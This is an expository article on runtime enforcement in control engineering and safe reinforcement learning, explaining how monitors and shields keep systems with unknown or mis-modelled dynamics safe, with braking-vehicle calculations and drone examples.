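# Why enforcing properties on systems with unknown dynamics takes both a monitor and a shield

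## Properties, monitors, shields and what it means not to know the dynamics

Runtime enforcement, a field of computer science and control engineering, studies how to make a system obey a stated requirement while it runs. Engineers use it when they cannot prove in advance that the system will meet the requirement, for instance because the design is too large to verify or because a learning algorithm keeps changing it. The field relies on two devices, a monitor and a shield. The monitor watches the running system and reports when a requirement, or an assumption behind it, fails. The shield sits between the component that makes decisions and the system it controls, and replaces dangerous decisions before they take effect. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes runtime verification, which observes a system, from runtime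 enforcement, which intervenes in it.

Enforcing a property is difficult when the designer has no trustworthy model of how the system responds to actions. A shield uses such a model to predict which actions are dangerous, so an incorrect model makes the shield unreliable. A monitor can reveal that the model is wrong, but detecting the error doesn't change how the system behaves. Whether a monitor and a shield together can achieve what neither can alone depends on timing and on how much the designer knows about the system, so both need to be defined precisely.

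### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s in a straight line towards a wall. Its designer believes that full braking slows it at 8 m/s², but the actual rate is 4 m/s², perhaps because the pads have worn or the load is heavier than planned. The brakes respond to commands with no delay. The requirement is that the vehicle never hits the wall.

The *state* of the vehicle consists of the numbers that matter for what happens next: its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$. An *action* is a command that can change the state, such as braking fully or letting the vehicle roll. Whatever picks the actions is the *controller*. It can be a person, a hand-written program, or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state,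 the action and any disturbance, meaning an outside influence, such as a gust of wind, that the controller did not choose:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$$

Over a short interval $\Delta$, full braking at deceleration $b$ takes the state $(d, v)$ to $(d - v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}b\Delta^2,\; v - b\Delta)$, as long as the vehicle is still moving. The designer's model $\hat f$ has $b = 8$, while the true $f$ has $b = 4$. The two rules agree on everything else, but this difference is a *model mismatch* because $b$ directly affects whether the vehicle can stop. A wrong figure for fuel consumption would also be an error, but it wouldn't matter to this requirement.

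One run of the system produces a *trace*, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots$ of states and actions. Monitors and shields work from traces and have no other access to $f$.

### Safety and liveness

A property is a set of traces, namely those the designer is willing to accept. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, split properties into two kinds with definitions that later work on enforcement takes over. In a *safety property*, something bad never happens, and if it does happen there is an identifiable point at which it did. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every trace $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

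$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{[..i]}\,\beta \notin P$$

That finite beginning is called a *bad prefix*. "The vehicle never hits the wall" is a safety property because a trace that ends in contact with the wall remains a violation whatever the vehicle does afterwards.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta$ in $P$. "The vehicle eventually reaches its depot" is a liveness property because the vehicle may still arrive after any number of hours without an arrival. Adding a deadline of one hour makes it a safety property, because an hour without an arrival is a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Shielding deals mostly with safety, because no finite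 trace is enough to show that a pure liveness property has been violated.

The definition of safety covers all conceivable sequences of states and ignores the dynamics. If the vehicle is one metre from the wall and still moving at 20 m/s, its trace is not yet a bad prefix, because a sequence in which it stands still at the next step is conceivable and would satisfy the property. Only the dynamics rule that sequence out. The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available action prevents the violation under the true dynamics. For a moving vehicle, it comes before the bad prefix is complete, and its position depends on $b$, whose value the designer has wrong.

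### Two functions with different outputs

Write $H$ for the set of finite traces that end in a state, which is to say the possible histories at a moment of decision. A monitor is a function from the observed trace to a verdict:

$$M: H \to \{\text{in order},\ \text{failed}\}$$

Monitors differ in what they check. A *property monitor* reports "failed" once the trace contains a bad prefix. As the vehicle approaches the wall, it reports that everything is in order until the moment of contact. A *model monitor* reads the same trace and checks each transition against the model that a guarantee relies on. The transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under action $a_t$ fits the model if $s_{t+1} = \hat f(s_t, a_t, w)$ for some disturbance $w$ in the range the designer allowed for. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully for one second from 20 m/s. The model predicts 12 m/s, but the speedometer shows 16. If no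 allowed disturbance explains the difference, the model monitor reports a failure, even though the vehicle hasn't hit anything.

The two verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction, because a careless driver with perfect brakes can hit the wall while the car behaves exactly as the model predicts.

Checks on the model are less common in the literature than checks on the property. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a learning controller takes only actions proven safe until the environment is observed to violate the proof's assumptions. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also makes its assumptions about the environment explicit, so that software can detect at runtime when one of them fails.

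A shield takes the history and the action the controller proposes, and returns the action that the system will execute:

$$\text{Sh}: H \times A \to A$$

A shield lets a proposed action through unchanged only if the action keeps the system inside the *safe set*, also known as the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes another action. The safe set is defined relative to the model, as the states from which some choice of actions avoids violating the property whatever the environment does.

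*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two placements. A post-posed shield comes after the controller and corrects its choice, as in the formula above. A preemptive shield comes before the controller and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. The history is among the inputs because some requirements depend on past events. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must become neither empty nor full, with a valve that must stay in position for at least three time steps between changes. The water level alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the valve may be closed now.

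Enforcement should be *sound*, meaning that no violation gets through, and *transparent*, meaning that the shield leaves compliant behaviour unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a shield that never lets the vehicle move is sound.

A monitor outputs a verdict rather than an action, so it affects the next state only if something is set up to act on that verdict. In *runtime assurance*, for example, a monitor watches a learning-based controller and hands control to a trusted backup, called a *fallback controller*, when the system leaves its permitted operating range. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that runtime assurance needs the backup and a condition for switching to it, "not simply an alarm".

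### From halting programs to correcting them

Monitors and shields both grew out of computer security, where the names overlapped. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied what he called execution monitoring, in which a mechanism watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to break a security policy. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A small automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", receives each step before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead. The "file read" state has no transition for sending, so the mechanism terminates any program that tries to send a message after reading a file.

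In the vocabulary above, Schneider's execution monitor is already a shield, but its only replacement action is to stop the program. Stopping is usually safe for a program on a computer, although Schneider noted that this kind of enforcement doesn't work for a policy with a deadline in seconds, because nobody can stop the passage of time. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s, however, does not come to rest just because the program driving it is terminated.

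Hardware designers faced a version of the same difficulty, because a circuit that controls something cannot halt or withhold its output until the situation becomes clearer. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) therefore proposed a component that reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output in the same time step, and they introduced the term "shield" for it. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, with three rules: the two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. A few logic gates can enforce the first two rules, but the third needs memory. Holding both lights at red forever would satisfy all three, so they also required minimum interference, meaning that the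 shield should deviate from the circuit's output only when it must, and then as little as possible.

Control engineers had meanwhile developed a similar structure by a different route. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* traces shielding back to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable safety controller supervises an unreliable one.

Alshiekh and colleagues then brought shields to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper. A learning controller has to try different actions, some of which can wreck the machine. The shield lets it explore while blocking actions that endanger the safety specification, which requires prediction. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet for a detector to pick up. Könighofer and colleagues make the general point that most work on runtime verification looks only at the trace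 so far, and that for self-learning systems a correction at the moment the trace starts to go wrong may come too late. To calculate how early the car must slow down, the shield needs a model of how cars slow down. Alshiekh and colleagues require a coarse abstraction of the environment that is conservative, meaning that it covers everything the real environment can do.

### Not knowing the controller and not knowing the environment

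The traffic-light shield needs no such model because its rules concern only signals that the shield itself reads or writes. Once the shield has set the lights, the property holds. Bloem and colleagues could therefore define a *generic shield*, which works for every circuit that meets whatever properties the engineers have already proved, and synthesize it without examining the circuit. In the vehicle example, by contrast, the shield writes brake commands but the property concerns distance, and the dynamics determine how braking affects distance. Waga and colleagues see a fundamental difference between enforcers in the older line of work, which overwrite a system's outputs, and shields for reinforcement learning, which block inputs that would lead to unsafe outputs.

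"Unknown" can therefore refer to two different things. Shields handle one of them, an unknown controller, well. A shield checks each proposed action before it takes effect, and the check is the same whether the action came from a careful engineer's program, a half-trained neural network or a saboteur. The shield doesn't need a model of the controller, because the controller can affect the world only through its actions, which the shield can observe.

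Sarwar and colleagues work through such a case with an adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind another car, and must stay more than 10 m away. Its faulty controller issues a series of acceleration commands that would violate this limit if left alone. The enforcer delays the first of these commands by about 0.3 seconds, suppresses a later one, and inserts a deceleration command at about 10.7 seconds. These changes keep the distance above 10 m. The enforcer has no information about what is wrong with the controller, but it does have equations of motion. The example also assumes that the car in front travels at a constant 50 km/h, so the calculation does not cover a leading car that brakes hard.

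That leading car is part of the environment, and an unknown environment is the hard case. The environment here means everything downstream of the shield's output, including other road users, the weather and the vehicle's own brakes. However carefully a shield checks proposed actions, it can't make up for a wrong prediction of their effects. Its guarantee holds for every controller, which is easy to achieve because the shield inspects every action anyway. A guarantee that held for all possible dynamics $f$ would be much more useful, but it cannot exist, because for any action, some conceivable dynamics would make that action a violation.

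Shield designers have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that their model of the environment is correct. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* identifies a key limitation of existing methods, which is that they treat the abstraction of the environment as fixed and correct. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested shields in a driving simulator. The method called for a deterministic model, and the researchers settled for a rather conservative one that "reflects the reality most of the time". They found it good enough to enforce the specification in their experiments, and noted that every new application would need its own tuning. This result is encouraging as engineering, but the guarantee is weak because the model could be wrong when the vehicle is near a wall.

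### Grades of ignorance

Dynamics are *unknown* when the designer has no model known to be correct, however confident the designer may be. For example, a designer who is certain that the brakes deliver 8 m/s², but has no good grounds for that certainty, is working with unknown dynamics. The designer may still know a good deal about the system, and what a shield can guarantee depends on how much.

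At the lowest level of knowledge, the designer knows nothing about the dynamics. The brake pedal might slow the vehicle, do nothing, or speed it up. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that with fully unknown dynamics nobody can guarantee safety even for the first step of execution, which is why the literature usually starts from partially known environments.

A designer who cannot write down the dynamics may still be able to sample them by acting and recording what happens. Waga and colleagues work in this setting. Their method builds a finite-state model from the learning controller's own experience, updates it during training, and repeatedly derives a new shield from it. Because the algorithm treats sufficiently similar situations alike, the shield can sometimes block a harmful action that the controller has never tried. It also has to permit actions on which it has no data, since otherwise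 the controller could not explore. In their experiments, the number of undesired events during training fell significantly. The method should be expected to reduce such events rather than eliminate them, because the shield lets an untried harmful action through the first time if nothing in the record resembles it.

Samples support a stronger claim if the designer also makes an assumption about the rule that produced them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) fits the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that returns a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. Its central theorem guarantees safety up to a chosen tolerance, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The conditions include that the true dynamics are Lipschitz continuous (a small change in state or action changes the outcome by at most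 a fixed multiple of that change) and that the margins are well calibrated, so that the true outcome lies within them with the stated probability. Whether these conditions hold depends on the real system. For example, a brake that fails abruptly at a certain temperature violates the continuity condition, and data gathered at lower temperatures would not reveal this.

Sometimes the designer has a *list of candidate models*, or a formula with one unknown number in it. For the vehicle, the candidates might be $b = 4$ and $b = 8$. A cautious shield permits only actions that are safe under every candidate the trace has not yet excluded, so it can permit more as candidates are ruled out. This approach can fail if the true model is not on the list. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) handles the case of an unknown parameter with a learned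 component that both infers the current dynamics and predicts the next state. Its guarantee also assumes that the prediction error stays below a known bound with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and it limits the average rate at which the controller incurs safety costs but does not rule out violations.

The easiest grade to work with is a *nominal model with bounded error*, in which the designer has a best guess $\hat f$ and a number $\varepsilon$ such that the true next state is never further than $\varepsilon$ from the predicted one. The shield then plans for the worst case within that bound. For the vehicle, the designer might put the braking deceleration at 8 m/s², give or take 1, so the shield would count on 7. The true value is 4, which is outside the bound. Like the nominal model, the bound can be wrong. The designer could in principle make it wide enough to be beyond doubt, but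 the shield would then have to keep the vehicle very slow.

Sampling would work for the vehicle in an empty car park, where one press of the brake pedal and a glance at the speedometer would reveal the true figure. But if the vehicle brakes for the first time on its way to the wall, it already depends on the answer when it takes its first measurement.

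## What a monitor can detect, and why detection does not prevent

In the vehicle example, the property monitor reports that everything is in order until the moment of contact. That verdict is too strong, because a finite trace can show that the vehicle hasn't hit the wall yet but not that it never will. Researchers in runtime verification therefore use three verdicts, one of which is inconclusive.

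### Satisfied, violated, undecided

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, derives each verdict from the possible continuations of the trace so far. If the monitor can read the whole state, and $\beta$ stands for a continuation of the finite trace $\sigma$, the rule is:

$$M(\sigma) = \begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if } \sigma\beta \in P \text{ for every } \beta\\ \text{violated} & \text{if } \sigma\beta \notin P \text{ for every } \beta\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

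A monitor gives "the vehicle eventually reaches its depot" the verdict "satisfied" on arrival, since nothing later can undo the arrival. It gives "the vehicle never hits the wall" the verdict "violated" on contact. Until then, the verdict is undecided, and it stays undecided throughout a safe journey because a later collision is always conceivable. "Satisfied" and "violated" are both final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the corresponding monitor states trap states, which the monitor never leaves.

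Some researchers divide the undecided verdict further. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a scheme with four verdicts, in which a trace that has not yet violated a safety property counts as "presumably true". This adds information about the trace but doesn't show whether a violation is imminent, so a vehicle one metre from the wall and moving at 20 m/s would still receive that verdict.

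For some properties, a monitor can only ever output "undecided". *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the example "Every request is acknowledged", with no deadline. A waiting request may still be acknowledged, and a future request may never be. Every finite trace therefore has one continuation that satisfies the property and another that violates it, which makes the property *unmonitorable*. By the usual definition, which Bollig credits to Pnueli and Zaks, a property is *monitorable* if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a definite verdict.

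All safety properties meet this condition. If some continuation of a finite trace violates the property, the extended trace has a bad prefix. If no continuation does, the verdict is already "satisfied". But the condition requires only that a verdict remain possible, so a monitor can observe an entire run without reaching a verdict on a monitorable property.

Which properties count as monitorable also depends on the definition. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats monitorability as a spectrum, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for comparing three competing definitions. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) shows that even unmonitorable properties can yield partial monitors. For example, Bollig classes "$p$ holds at the second step, or $p$ holds infinitely often" as unmonitorable,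 but a monitor can still report "satisfied" as soon as it sees $p$ hold at the second step. Otherwise, it can never reach a verdict.

These definitions assume that the trace reaches the monitor intact, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. Ferguson and colleagues mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and drones whose dropped telemetry causes spurious readings. A repeated or out-of-order message doesn't change the verdict on "the vehicle never hits the wall", but losing the one message that records the contact would hide the violation.

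### How knowledge of the system changes the verdict

So far the monitor has considered every conceivable continuation, treating the system as a black box. Suppose instead that engineers know the server acknowledges each request within five steps or discards it. A request that has waited for six steps will then never be acknowledged. The monitor now needs to consider only the continuations that this server can produce, and the property fails in all of them, so the verdict is "violated". The same property has become monitorable because the engineers' knowledge excludes the continuations in which a late acknowledgement arrives.

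Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove a result of this kind for data minimisation, a privacy requirement that a program collect only data it uses. In their version, for any two values of an input, there must be some setting of the other inputs for which the two values lead to different outputs. Their example is a program that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and returns $x$, which violates the requirement because it does not use $y$. A black-box monitor might observe that the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ both give 1. It cannot conclude from this that the program violates the requirement, because the two values of $y$ might lead to different outputs for some other $x$, and no finite number of runs can cover every $x$. A monitor with access to the code can establish that no such $x$ exists, so it can report a violation after the same two runs.

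Relying on this kind of knowledge can also produce wrong verdicts. If the server actually acknowledges requests late when it is busy, the monitor outputs "violated" for a trace that goes on to satisfy the property. A property monitor that relies on a model is therefore only as reliable as the model, unless a model monitor catches the model's error.

### Why "violated" comes too late

A black-box monitor outputs "violated" only once the bad prefix is complete, which for the vehicle means on contact. Knowledge of the dynamics makes the verdict earlier, but not early enough to help. Suppose the monitor has the true braking rate of 4 m/s² and considers only the continuations that such brakes allow. From 20 m/s, the vehicle needs

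$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 4} = 50 \text{ m}$$

to stop. At 51 m from the wall, full braking still avoids the collision, so the verdict is "undecided". At 49 m, if the vehicle is still moving at 20 m/s, no continuation avoids it, and the verdict is "violated". The monitor has reported the collision well before it happens, but braking can no longer prevent it.

The same holds for every safety property, however good the monitor's model is. As long as some available action can still prevent the violation, at least one continuation satisfies the property, so a correct monitor cannot yet output "violated". The verdict can still be used to start an investigation or keep a damaged vehicle off the road, but it comes too late to prevent the collision.

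The verdict may come even later if the monitor cannot observe the fault directly. Bollig describes a system that emits a signal $p$ at every step. After a hidden error, it can continue to emit $p$ for any finite number of steps before it switches permanently to another signal, $r$. A monitor will detect every error, since $r$ appears only after an error and always appears eventually. However, the detection delay has no upper limit.

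### Predicting a violation from past states

A monitor can warn before a violation is certain. It can predict the most likely continuation and check whether that one fails, rather than wait until every continuation fails.

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do this without a model of either the dynamics or the controller. Their monitor reads the state every $\tau$ seconds and extrapolates each component of it separately as a function of time. For this it uses a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its value and derivatives there. A black box doesn't supply derivatives, so the monitor estimates them from the latest samples $x_0, x_{-1}, x_{-2}, \dots$ by taking backward differences:

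$$\nabla^1 x_0 = \frac{x_0 - x_{-1}}{\tau}, \qquad \nabla^i x_0 = \frac{\nabla^{i-1} x_0 - \nabla^{i-1} x_{-1}}{\tau}$$

If $x$ is a distance, the first difference estimates the velocity and the second estimates the acceleration. The monitor inserts these estimates into a polynomial of degree $l$, which gives the predicted state $m$ steps ahead:

$$\bar x_m = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l} \frac{\nabla^i x_0}{i!}\,(m\tau)^i$$

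It repeats this for every step up to a chosen horizon and warns if any of the predicted states is unsafe.

Suppose the vehicle is rolling towards the wall, and the last three distances, taken 0.1 s apart, are 24, 22 and 20 m. The most recent first difference is $(20-22)/0.1 = -20$ m/s. The one before it is also $-20$ m/s, so the second difference is zero. The predicted distance one second ahead is $20 - 20 \cdot 1 + 0 = 0$ m, so the monitor warns.

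Henzinger and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the prediction error. In simplified form it is

$$|x_m - \bar x_m| \;\le\; \frac{B_{l+1}}{(l+1)!}\,(m\tau)^{l+1} + C\tau + \mathcal{O}(\tau^2)$$

where $B_{l+1}$ limits the size of the $(l+1)$-th derivative between now and the predicted moment, and $C$ depends on similar limits for the second to the $(l+1)$-th derivatives. The first term covers the part of the motion that a polynomial of degree $l$ leaves out, and it grows quickly with the look-ahead $m\tau$. The second term comes from the estimated derivatives. For instance, a difference between two samples gives the average velocity between them and not the velocity at the later one, and the discrepancy shrinks as the samples move closer together.

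The bound holds only if the trajectory is $l+1$ times continuously differentiable, though the algorithm also runs on trajectories that are less smooth. A brake that suddenly fails, for example, makes the acceleration jump, which breaks the assumption just when a warning matters most. Even for a smooth trajectory, $B_{l+1}$ describes the future motion of a system whose dynamics are unknown, so its value has to come from another source. If $l = 1$ and the acceleration never exceeds 4 m/s², the bound's first term is 2 m at a look-ahead of 1 s, 12.5 m at 2.5 s and 50 m at 5 s.

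In their main experiment, Henzinger and colleagues simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to stay more than 0.5 m from the edges of the track. They used 54 controllers that follow a planned path and 16 that steer towards the widest gap, and sampled the state every 0.01 s. They compared their monitor with *time-to-collision*, a common measure in autonomous driving that is calculated as if the car will continue in a straight line at its current speed.

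| Controllers and look-ahead | Violations preceded by a warning: Taylor monitor | Violations preceded by a warning: time-to-collision | Safe cases without a warning: Taylor monitor | Safe cases without a warning: time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following, 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| Path-following, 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 76.4% |
| Gap-seeking, 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
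| Gap-seeking, 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 73.8% | 80.2% |

The Taylor monitor missed very few violations, and at most settings it first warned of a violation almost a full look-ahead period in advance. It gave more false alarms than time-to-collision for the gap-seeking controllers, whose trajectories are less smooth. In a second experiment with a simulated F-16 fighter jet, neither method missed a violation, and the Taylor monitor predicted the smallest safety margin with an error of 72 feet, compared with 109 feet for time-to-collision.

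These are strong results for a method that needs so little information. However, the predictions for the car extend at most one second ahead and assume that the current controller stays in charge. The polynomial is a function of time, with no variable for the action, so it can't be used to predict whether braking would still help. Henzinger and colleagues leave the response to another component, such as a fail-safe backup controller.

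### Learning a model from recorded runs

Predicting further ahead requires more than extrapolating smoothly from the last few samples. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a *hidden Markov model* of the whole system from simulated runs. The model consists of a finite set of states, a probability for each transition between them, and observations that depend on the state. The monitor can read only the observations. In one scenario, an aircraft is about to land on a runway that ground vehicles are crossing, and its cameras report the vehicles' positions with some error. From the observations so far, the monitor calculates the *risk*, the probability of a violation within a given number of steps, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

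Probabilities learned from limited data may be wrong. Skurka and colleagues therefore replace each transition probability with an interval, and their monitor outputs the highest risk under any model within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than it would with the true model.

Each interval starts out almost as wide as possible and narrows as data come in. Suppose a transition has the interval $[0.01, 0.99]$, which counts for as much as 10 past observations. In the new data, the system visits the state 90 times and takes this transition 9 times. The new limits are

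$$\frac{10 \cdot 0.01 + 9}{10 + 90} = 0.091 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10 \cdot 0.99 + 9}{10 + 90} = 0.189$$

If new data conflict with the existing intervals, the update rule can give the old intervals less weight. After each round, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible risk for a set of test traces. Where the two are far apart, it collects more runs from the same region of the model, so that it also gets enough data on rare situations.

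In a benchmark with two robots and 1,001 states, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk of collision for almost half of the traces. The interval model overestimated it almost every time, which is the safer error. Skurka and colleagues also tested two methods that learn to predict risk from data without a model of the system, and both were less accurate. But the interval model was slower, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate in a larger version of the benchmark, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary model.

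The method needs a complete list of the states and possible transitions, which Skurka and colleagues derive from domain knowledge such as Newtonian physics. When they withheld some variables in a benchmark based on snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Brake wear could be such a variable for the vehicle. Size is also a problem. On the two largest benchmarks, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, the learned monitors were far from the ideal one, and the full version of the larger benchmark did not finish within 12 hours. The learner also needs runs that end in a violation or come close to one, and these are much easier to get in a simulator than with a real vehicle.

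Like the Taylor polynomial, the learned model describes the system under its present controller. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes an architecture that comes closer to comparing actions. The controller supplies several predicted continuations, for instance one for each candidate manoeuvre. The monitor uses the history to determine which requirements currently apply and rejects the continuations that violate them. A separate decision mechanism chooses among the rest. The monitor does not check whether the predictions are accurate. If they assume a braking rate of 8 m/s², it will accept a plan to start braking 30 m from the wall, because the vehicle is predicted to stop after 25 m.

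### The warning at 20 metres

Even a perfect prediction can come too late. Suppose the predictor looks one second ahead while the vehicle rolls towards the wall at a constant 20 m/s. The extrapolation is exact, and the monitor warns at 20 m. If full braking starts in the same instant, at the true rate of 4 m/s², the vehicle reaches the wall at a speed of

$$\sqrt{v^2 - 2bd} = \sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 20} = \sqrt{240} \approx 15.5 \text{ m/s}$$

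The warning reduced the collision speed by less than a quarter. It came 1.5 seconds after the vehicle passed 50 m, the last point at which it could have avoided the collision.

For the warning to come in time, the distance the vehicle covers within the horizon $H$ must be at least its stopping distance:

$$vH \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H \ge \frac{v}{2b}$$

The horizon has to be at least 2.5 s with the true brakes, but 1.25 s appears to be enough with the designer's figure of 8 m/s². A designer who added a margin of one fifth would choose 1.5 s, so the warning would come 30 m from the wall. The designer would expect the vehicle to stop 5 m short of the wall, but it would hit the wall at 12.6 m/s.

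The formula also shows that choosing a horizon implicitly assumes a minimum braking rate. A horizon of $H$ is long enough only if $b \ge v/2H$. At 20 m/s, a one-second horizon requires brakes that deliver at least 10 m/s², while a ten-second horizon requires only 1 m/s². The longer horizon needs a weaker assumption, but it brings larger prediction errors and more false alarms. Setting the alarm at a fixed distance from the wall also requires assuming a braking rate, because the safe distance depends on it.

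An early warning is also useless if nothing responds to it. If the monitor warns at 200 m and the vehicle continues at 20 m/s, it hits the wall ten seconds later, just as it would have without a monitor. A useful warning therefore requires both an assumption about the dynamics, so that it comes while the crash can still be avoided, and something that acts on it.

### Whether a person can respond

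One objection is that a person can supply the action, since a driver who hears the alarm can brake. This is true, but the monitor is then no longer working alone. The driver overrides the controller's action, which is the job of a shield, and needs time to do it. If the driver takes $\rho$ seconds to notice the alarm, decide what to do and press the pedal, the monitor must warn at a distance of at least

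$$d_{\text{warn}} \ge v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The warning at 20 m fails this test even for a driver who reacts instantly. A warning at 60 m leaves the driver $(60-50)/20 = 0.5$ seconds to respond. Because of the error in the braking rate, the designer expects the vehicle to stop within 25 m and believes the driver has 1.75 seconds.

The objection is much stronger when danger develops slowly. Suppose a water tank is 40 litres short of full and fills at 0.1 litres per second. An operator has 400 seconds to close the valve before the tank overflows, so a delay of a minute does no harm. *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, a research overview, notes that engineers typically use monitors where some predefined measure, such as stopping a car, resolves the danger. For the tank, that measure is closing the valve. If the valve no longer shuts off the water, the operator has the same 400 seconds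 to find another way to stop the flow.

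## What a shield guarantees, and how a wrong model defeats it

Unlike a monitor, a shield intervenes without waiting for a driver to react. It needs the safe set to determine when it must intervene. The designer usually calculates this set from a model before the system runs, so at runtime the shield only has to check the current state and the proposed action against it.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

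The calculation treats the system as a two-player game, called a *safety game*. The agent picks the actions, and the environment picks the disturbances, such as wind or worn brakes. The agent wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the result hold for every disturbance that the model allows.

The algorithm builds up a set $D$ of dangerous states, starting from the unsafe states $U$. In each pass, it adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, some disturbance leads into the set:

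$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is a } w \text{ with } \hat f(s,a,w) \in D_k\,\}$$

It stops when a pass adds nothing, which has to happen eventually if the number of states is finite. The states outside the final set form the safe set $W$. Every state in $W$ has at least one action that keeps the system in $W$ under all disturbances, since the algorithm would otherwise have added the state to $D$. The shield permits exactly those actions:

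$$\text{Allowed}(s) = \{\,a : \hat f(s,a,w) \in W \text{ for every } w\,\}$$

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the algorithm with a delivery drone on a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. Cells 5A and 5B are unsafe because a building occupies them. In the part of the grid the article works through, the drone flies north or east, and a southwest wind can push it northeast instead. From cell 4A, flying east ends in the building with or without wind. Flying north normally leads to 4B, but the wind can push the drone into 5B. Since both actions can end in a crash, the algorithm adds 4A to the dangerous set in its first pass.

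From 3A, neither action can reach the building in one move, but both can end in 4B, so if 4B is dangerous, the next pass marks 3A as dangerous too. On the article's map, the algorithm finds cells from which the wind can force a crash in one, two or three moves, and a drone in the outermost of these cells has not yet done anything that looks risky.

Bloem and colleagues solve a similar game for traffic lights, but there the environment moves first. The shield receives the signal for an approaching emergency vehicle before it sets the lights, so its output only has to be safe for that signal. The drone's shield must approve a move before the wind acts, so the move has to be safe whatever the wind does next.

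The algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle environments with billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Designers therefore leave out features that do not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Deciding what to leave out requires some knowledge of the dynamics. For example, omitting brake temperature makes a model of the vehicle smaller, but the model is wrong if the brakes weaken when hot.

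The vehicle's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm cannot go through them one by one. Fortunately, the safe set follows directly from the stopping distance. If $\hat b$ is the braking rate in the model, then

$$W = \left\{(d,v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2\hat b}\right\}$$

### Learning behind a shield

Könighofer and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a drone with and without a shield. The drone had to deliver packages without hitting a building or a second drone. It gained reward for reaching the target and lost reward for collisions and for every step. For the shield's calculation, the researchers assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision.

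Without the shield, the drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, but it collided many times first. The article plots the running total of collisions, averaged over five runs, on a scale that goes up to 1,500. With the shield, the drone never collided and reached a similar reward in a fraction of the time.

The lack of collisions was expected, because the drone flew in the same kind of grid world that the researchers had used to calculate the shield. The faster learning is more informative. The shield handled the hardest part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, since visiting unsafe states sometimes helps a learner generalise.

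### When some risk is unavoidable

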